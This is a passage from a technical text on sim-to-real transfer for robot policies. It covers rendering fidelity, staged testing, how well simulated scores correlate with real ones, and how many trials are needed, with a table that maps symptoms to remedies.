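With equal time, a simple simulator gets credit for its speed. With equal data, it doesn't, so its errors are all that can affect the result. Rearranging the definition of the transfer gap shows how the two effects combine:

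deployment score = score in the training simulator − transfer gap

More training experience raises a policy's score in its training simulator, while missing detail increases the loss on transfer. The policy trained in Galactic scored 86.7 there and lost 60.3 on transfer, leaving 26.4, compared with 0 for the policy trained in Habitat 2.0. It did better because 5 billion steps of training raised its score by more than it lost on transfer. For Spot, kinematic training in Habitat improved both the simulated score and the transfer. The kinematic policies succeeded in 93.3% of episodes in a simulated copy of the lobby and 100% in the real one, while the force-based policies fell from 60% to 40%.

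Jin and colleagues' experiment measures only the effect of fidelity on a fixed set of demonstrations. Their high level can trace up to 32 × 8 = 256 path segments per pixel, compared with 4 × 4 = 16 at the medium level. Doing 16 times as much rendering work is practical for 100 demonstrations per task, but it could slow reinforcement learning considerably. If rendering took 18% of the training time at the medium level, as in the cube-picking task timed earlier, making it 16 times slower would multiply the total time by 0.82 + 0.18 × 16 = 3.7. An agent would then get 27 million frames at the high level in the time it needs for 100 million at the medium level.

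Whether better images are worth losing three quarters of the training frames depends on how much the agent is still learning. The policy in Habitat 2.0 was still improving after 200 million steps, so losing that many frames would have hurt it badly. An agent that stops improving after 20 million steps would lose almost nothing and could gain from the better images. None of these four studies trained reinforcement-learning agents at several rendering levels for equal time, which is the comparison most needed for deciding how far to simplify a simulator's images.

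## Testing a policy before deployment

Developers can't tell from published studies whether a particular simulator kept enough detail for a particular task, so they have to test the policy itself. A sensible order is to test it in the training simulator, then unchanged in a full-detail simulator, and then in a small number of trials on the robot. Each stage takes more resources per episode than the one before. Testing in this order also helps narrow down the cause of a failure, because moving a policy straight from flat grey simulated rooms to a real kitchen changes the images, physics and sensors all at once.

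### What each stage can reveal

A test in the training simulator should use new layouts and starting positions but keep the usual rendering and physics. A low score means the policy hasn't learned the task or its images lack necessary information, so a harder test would be of little use. A high score is weak evidence that the policy will transfer. Almuzairee and Christensen's policies with the smallest images did well at this stage but failed on the robot.

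The full-detail simulator should use the same layouts and starting states as the plain one, so that the developer can compare each failure with an episode that succeeded in the plain version. Changing one visual factor at a time is most useful. The policy's weights must stay fixed, because even brief fine-tuning on detailed images could repair the weakness the test is meant to find. If the policy will only run in the full-detail simulator, testing can end at this stage.

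Robot trials expose the policy to delays, sensor faults, wear and whatever else both simulators leave out. A few trials are enough to detect a serious problem, but not to measure the success rate precisely. If the simulator predicts 90% success and the robot succeeds in only 12 of 20 attempts, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because at a true rate of 90% a result that bad would occur in about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 attempts. But 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 68% to 99%.

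Because robot trials are scarce, it makes sense to record more than whether each one succeeded. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting failures into types, such as missed grasps, dropped objects, unreachable targets and bad decisions, and comparing the robot's path with the simulated one. A missed grasp often comes from misjudging where the object is, while a dropped kettle may indicate a problem with friction or grip strength.

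### Separating visual failures from physical ones

If the two simulators can exchange states, a developer can combine the physics of one with the images of the other. Suppose the kettle-finding robot gets these success rates:

| | Training physics | Detailed physics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain images | 92% | 88% |
| Detailed images | 55% | 51% |

Switching to detailed images lowers the policy's performance by 37 points, while switching to detailed physics lowers it by only 4. Each drop is the same whether or not the other change is made, so this policy needs work on how it handles images. If a privileged teacher, which never receives images, also fails in the detailed simulator, unfamiliar images can't be the only problem.

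The developer can record camera images and joint positions during a trial on the robot, recreate the same moments in the simulator, and give the policy both sets of images without moving the robot. If the policy chooses different actions for matching moments, the cause is the difference between the images. If the actions agree but the robot still misses its target, the cause is more likely to be how the robot moves. A policy with memory needs the whole recorded sequence rather than separate frames.

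Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, ran two tests with a real robot arm connected to a simulator. In the first, the policy received real images, but the real arm moved to the joint positions that the simulated arm had reached, and performance didn't drop. In the second, the policy received simulated images while the real arm carried out its actions and the simulated arm copied the real arm's positions. Performance fell by about 25% across three tasks.

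Jain and colleagues conclude that the images were the main source of error. But the second test measured success in the simulator, where the objects were simulated too, so some of the 25% could come from simulated contact between the gripper and the objects.

### Checking that a simulator predicts robot results

A detailed simulator is useful as a test only if policies that do better in it also do better on the robot. To check this, a team runs several policies in both and calculates the correlation between their scores:

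r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here sᵢ is policy i's score in the simulator, tᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and t̄ are the averages. The result is 1 if the points (sᵢ, tᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if the scores are unrelated.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time on the robot and 70%, 40% and 45% in the simulator. The correlation is 0.94, although the simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order. A second measure, mean maximum rank violation, accounts for the size of such mistakes. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any policy the simulator ranks wrongly against it, then averages these differences across all policies. Here the differences are 0, 5 and 5 points, which average 3.3. Choosing the wrong one of the last two policies would lower the real success rate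 by only 5 points.

Neither measure shows whether a policy's success rate in the simulator matches its success rate in deployment. If a simulator halved every policy's success rate, the correlation would still be 1. That simulator could help a team choose its best policy, but not decide whether that policy is good enough to deploy.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, introduced a check of whether navigation results in a simulator predict results on a real robot. They scanned a room containing cardboard obstacles and ran nine trained models in both the real room and its copy in the Habitat simulator. Nearly every model succeeded almost all the time in the simulator, but success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL (success weighted by path length).

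Much of the problem came from collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped on contact. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no random error, and raised the correlations to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. Of the 36 pairs of models, the number ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from 9 to 5.

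They chose this setting from 22 combinations using the same nine models, so the correlation might be lower for new models. Simplifying the geometry may also lower the correlation. In their experiment, deleting 5% of the triangles from the scanned room reduced it by 23%, though deleting triangles may leave holes, which careful mesh simplification avoids.

A general-purpose benchmark can favor policies that perform worse after deployment. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared image networks for robots. Scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with results on real robots, compared with 0.895 for simulations designed to match the real tasks.

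### PolaRiS and its texture-free scenes

Jain and colleagues built PolaRiS, a simulator for testing robot arms that follow written instructions. Someone films a scene for a few minutes, and the system turns the video into Gaussian splats for the images and a mesh for the physics. Another program generates the movable objects from photographs. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

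The conference version of *POLARIS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues) compared how five policies performed in six real scenes and in simulated copies of them. Each policy made 20 real attempts and 50 simulated ones per scene, with partial credit for steps such as reaching and lifting an object. The average correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.83. The preprint reported 0.9, and the difference may be partly because the conference version repeatedly resampled episodes, which adds noise.

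These policies had learned from real images, so the simulator was the unfamiliar setting. Without adjustment, their simulated scores were too unreliable to rank them. Jain and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each policy for 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data, with the simulated data drawn from 15 other scenes. They used the fine-tuned policies only in the simulator and ran the original ones on the robot. The fine-tuning corrects for faults in the simulator's images, but for a policy that learned in a simplified simulator, it would hide the transfer gap that the developer wants to measure.

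Jain and colleagues also tested how much visual detail the simulator needed. They made four versions of the scenes: one with splats, one with ray tracing, one without background textures and one without any textures. Each version had fine-tuning data in its own style. All four gave fairly good correlations, and splats gave the best. They conclude that visual fidelity is not the only thing that makes a simulator predictive.

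The comparison puts ray tracing at a disadvantage, because the ray-traced scenes took their surface colours from the mesh that the system had extracted from the splats, so their surfaces may have been less detailed. The texture-free results are encouraging for anyone with a plain test simulator, but only if the policies have already adapted to its style and the scenes copy real places.

Jain and colleagues contrast this with the hand-built LIBERO tasks. Even after much longer fine-tuning on those tasks, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some performed well on the robot and others poorly. The LIBERO scores couldn't be used to rank the policies because nearly all of them were high, and success rates in Habitat had the same problem.

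PolaRiS was robust to errors in its physics. When Jain and colleagues varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the arm's control settings by up to 10%, every policy scored lower, but the correlation between simulated and real scores stayed at or above 0.76. They acknowledge that the scores still differ considerably in absolute terms.

### Highlights and shadows

In *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (May 2026) presented VISER, a benchmark with more than 1,000 objects whose materials reflect light realistically. They first tested which visual effects change the performance of policies trained on real images. In one task, a robot arm had to put an aubergine in a pot. It succeeded 90% of the time when the simulated pot had shiny highlights and 10% when it didn't, compared with 100% in reality. The arm always picked up the aubergine, but without highlights it failed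 to find the pot's opening.

The shadows in a simulator also affected how well it predicted real performance. When the arm had to put a spoon on a towel, it succeeded 42% of the time in reality. In simulation, it succeeded 49% of the time with soft shadows, 12% without shadows and 0% with the hard-edged shadows that simple renderers often draw. Adding detail to a test simulator can therefore make it less predictive if the detail looks wrong.

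Zhu and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.92 between VISER and reality, but they calculated each correlation across tasks for a single policy. One policy had a correlation of 0.999 over four tasks, and another had 0.85 over five. These results suggest that VISER can predict which tasks will be hard for a policy, but they don't show whether it can predict which of several policies is best.

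### How far to trust a high correlation

Several other recent papers report correlations above 0.9 between simulated and real scores. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, using results from 752 real episodes. Its correlations for opening and closing things are less certain because there were fewer episodes. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 for four policies on three tasks at several levels of difficulty. Mixing levels of difficulty can raise a correlation by itself, because hard conditions lower both simulated and real scores even if the simulator can't separate two similar policies.

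A simulator's correlation can also depend on the test procedure. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) report an average correlation of 0.911 across seven tasks without fine-tuning any policy on simulated images. When they tested PolaRiS in the same way, its correlation was more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS relies on fine-tuning, so this doesn't contradict its own results.

Most of these studies compare few policies, so their correlations are imprecise. A correlation of 0.83 among five policies in a single scene has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 0.99. For the nine models of Kadian and colleagues, the correlation of 0.875 has an interval of 0.50 to 0.97. Averaging over several scenes helps, but running more episodes with the same policies reduces only the noise in each score.

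### Good for training, poor for evaluation

A training simulator can use absurd colours or move the robot without forces, as in the Spot trials, if the resulting skills carry over to reality. An evaluation simulator has to penalise the mistakes that matter in reality. A robot may learn good routes through a kitchen in a kinematic simulator, but the same simulator can give a perfect score to a policy that drives too fast to stop. Testing in the training simulator also gives high scores to policies that exploit its faults, as the corner-cutting models in Habitat did.

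Rendering can be too slow for training but fast enough for testing. VISER renders about 20 frames per second on one RTX 4090, so 100 million training frames would take about 58 days, while a test of 1,000 episodes with 200 frames each would take less than three hours.

### How many trials are enough

A policy with a true success rate p has a pⁿ chance of succeeding in all of n independent trials. At a true rate of 78%, the chance of 15 successes in 15 trials is 0.78¹⁵, or about 2.4%. A 95% confidence interval normally excludes rates that would make such a good result less than 2.5% likely, so 15 out of 15 gives an interval from about 78% to 100%.

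For rates that aren't close to 0% or 100%, the margin of error is approximately

error = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

When trained with randomly coloured surfaces, DoorMan succeeded in 67.5% of 120 trials. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.675 · 0.325/120) = 0.084, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 76%. Reducing the margin to 5 percentage points at a success rate near 70% would take about 320 trials. Kadian and colleagues needed six minutes per robot run, and at that rate, testing one policy would take 32 hours.

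These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Kadian and colleagues ran each model 45 times in the real room, but this consisted of three layouts with five routes each, and three runs of every route. If a chair blocks the view on one route, the robot will probably fail there all three times. With m runs per route and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes on the same route, the equivalent number of independent trials is

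n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ were 0.8, the 45 runs would provide as much information as about 17 independent runs. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the five routes in each layout pass the same obstacles.

Spot's 15 successes came from three policies on the same five routes. If the route largely determines the outcome, the evidence is closer to 5 successes in 5 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. A team that deployed one of those policies would also have only five trials of it. Training several policies from different random seeds tests whether the training method is reliable, not whether a particular policy is.

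If the policy and the simulator involve no other randomness, repeating a random seed produces the same episode every time, so 1,000 runs from 25 seeds give only 25 different results. Testing on new routes and layouts is therefore more informative than repeating old ones. When a team has to use repeats, it can estimate the margin of error by resampling whole routes instead of single episodes.

### From symptom to remedy

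| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low success even in the training simulator | Unfinished learning, or information missing from the images | Train a policy on exact state and compare | Train longer, raise the resolution or add memory |
| Success falls when only the images become detailed | Unfamiliar appearance | Return to plain images and keep the detailed physics | Vary the appearance in training or fine-tune on detailed images |
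| The robot heads competently for the wrong object | Shortcut | Put the suspected cue and the goal in different places | Separate the two in training |
| Every reach misses in the same direction | Camera or table in a different position | Compare real and simulated images of the same pose | Measure the position again and vary it in training |
| Sensible actions, but the robot overshoots or slips | Physics or delays | Send the same commands to the robot and simulator | Add measured motion errors or vary the physics |
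| All policies pass in the simulator but differ on the robot | Test too easy, or a fault that policies exploit | Watch for impossible movements and correlate the scores | Fix the fault or use harder episodes |
| Repeats agree, but routes differ widely | Too few independent trials | Calculate success separately for each route | Test on new routes and layouts |
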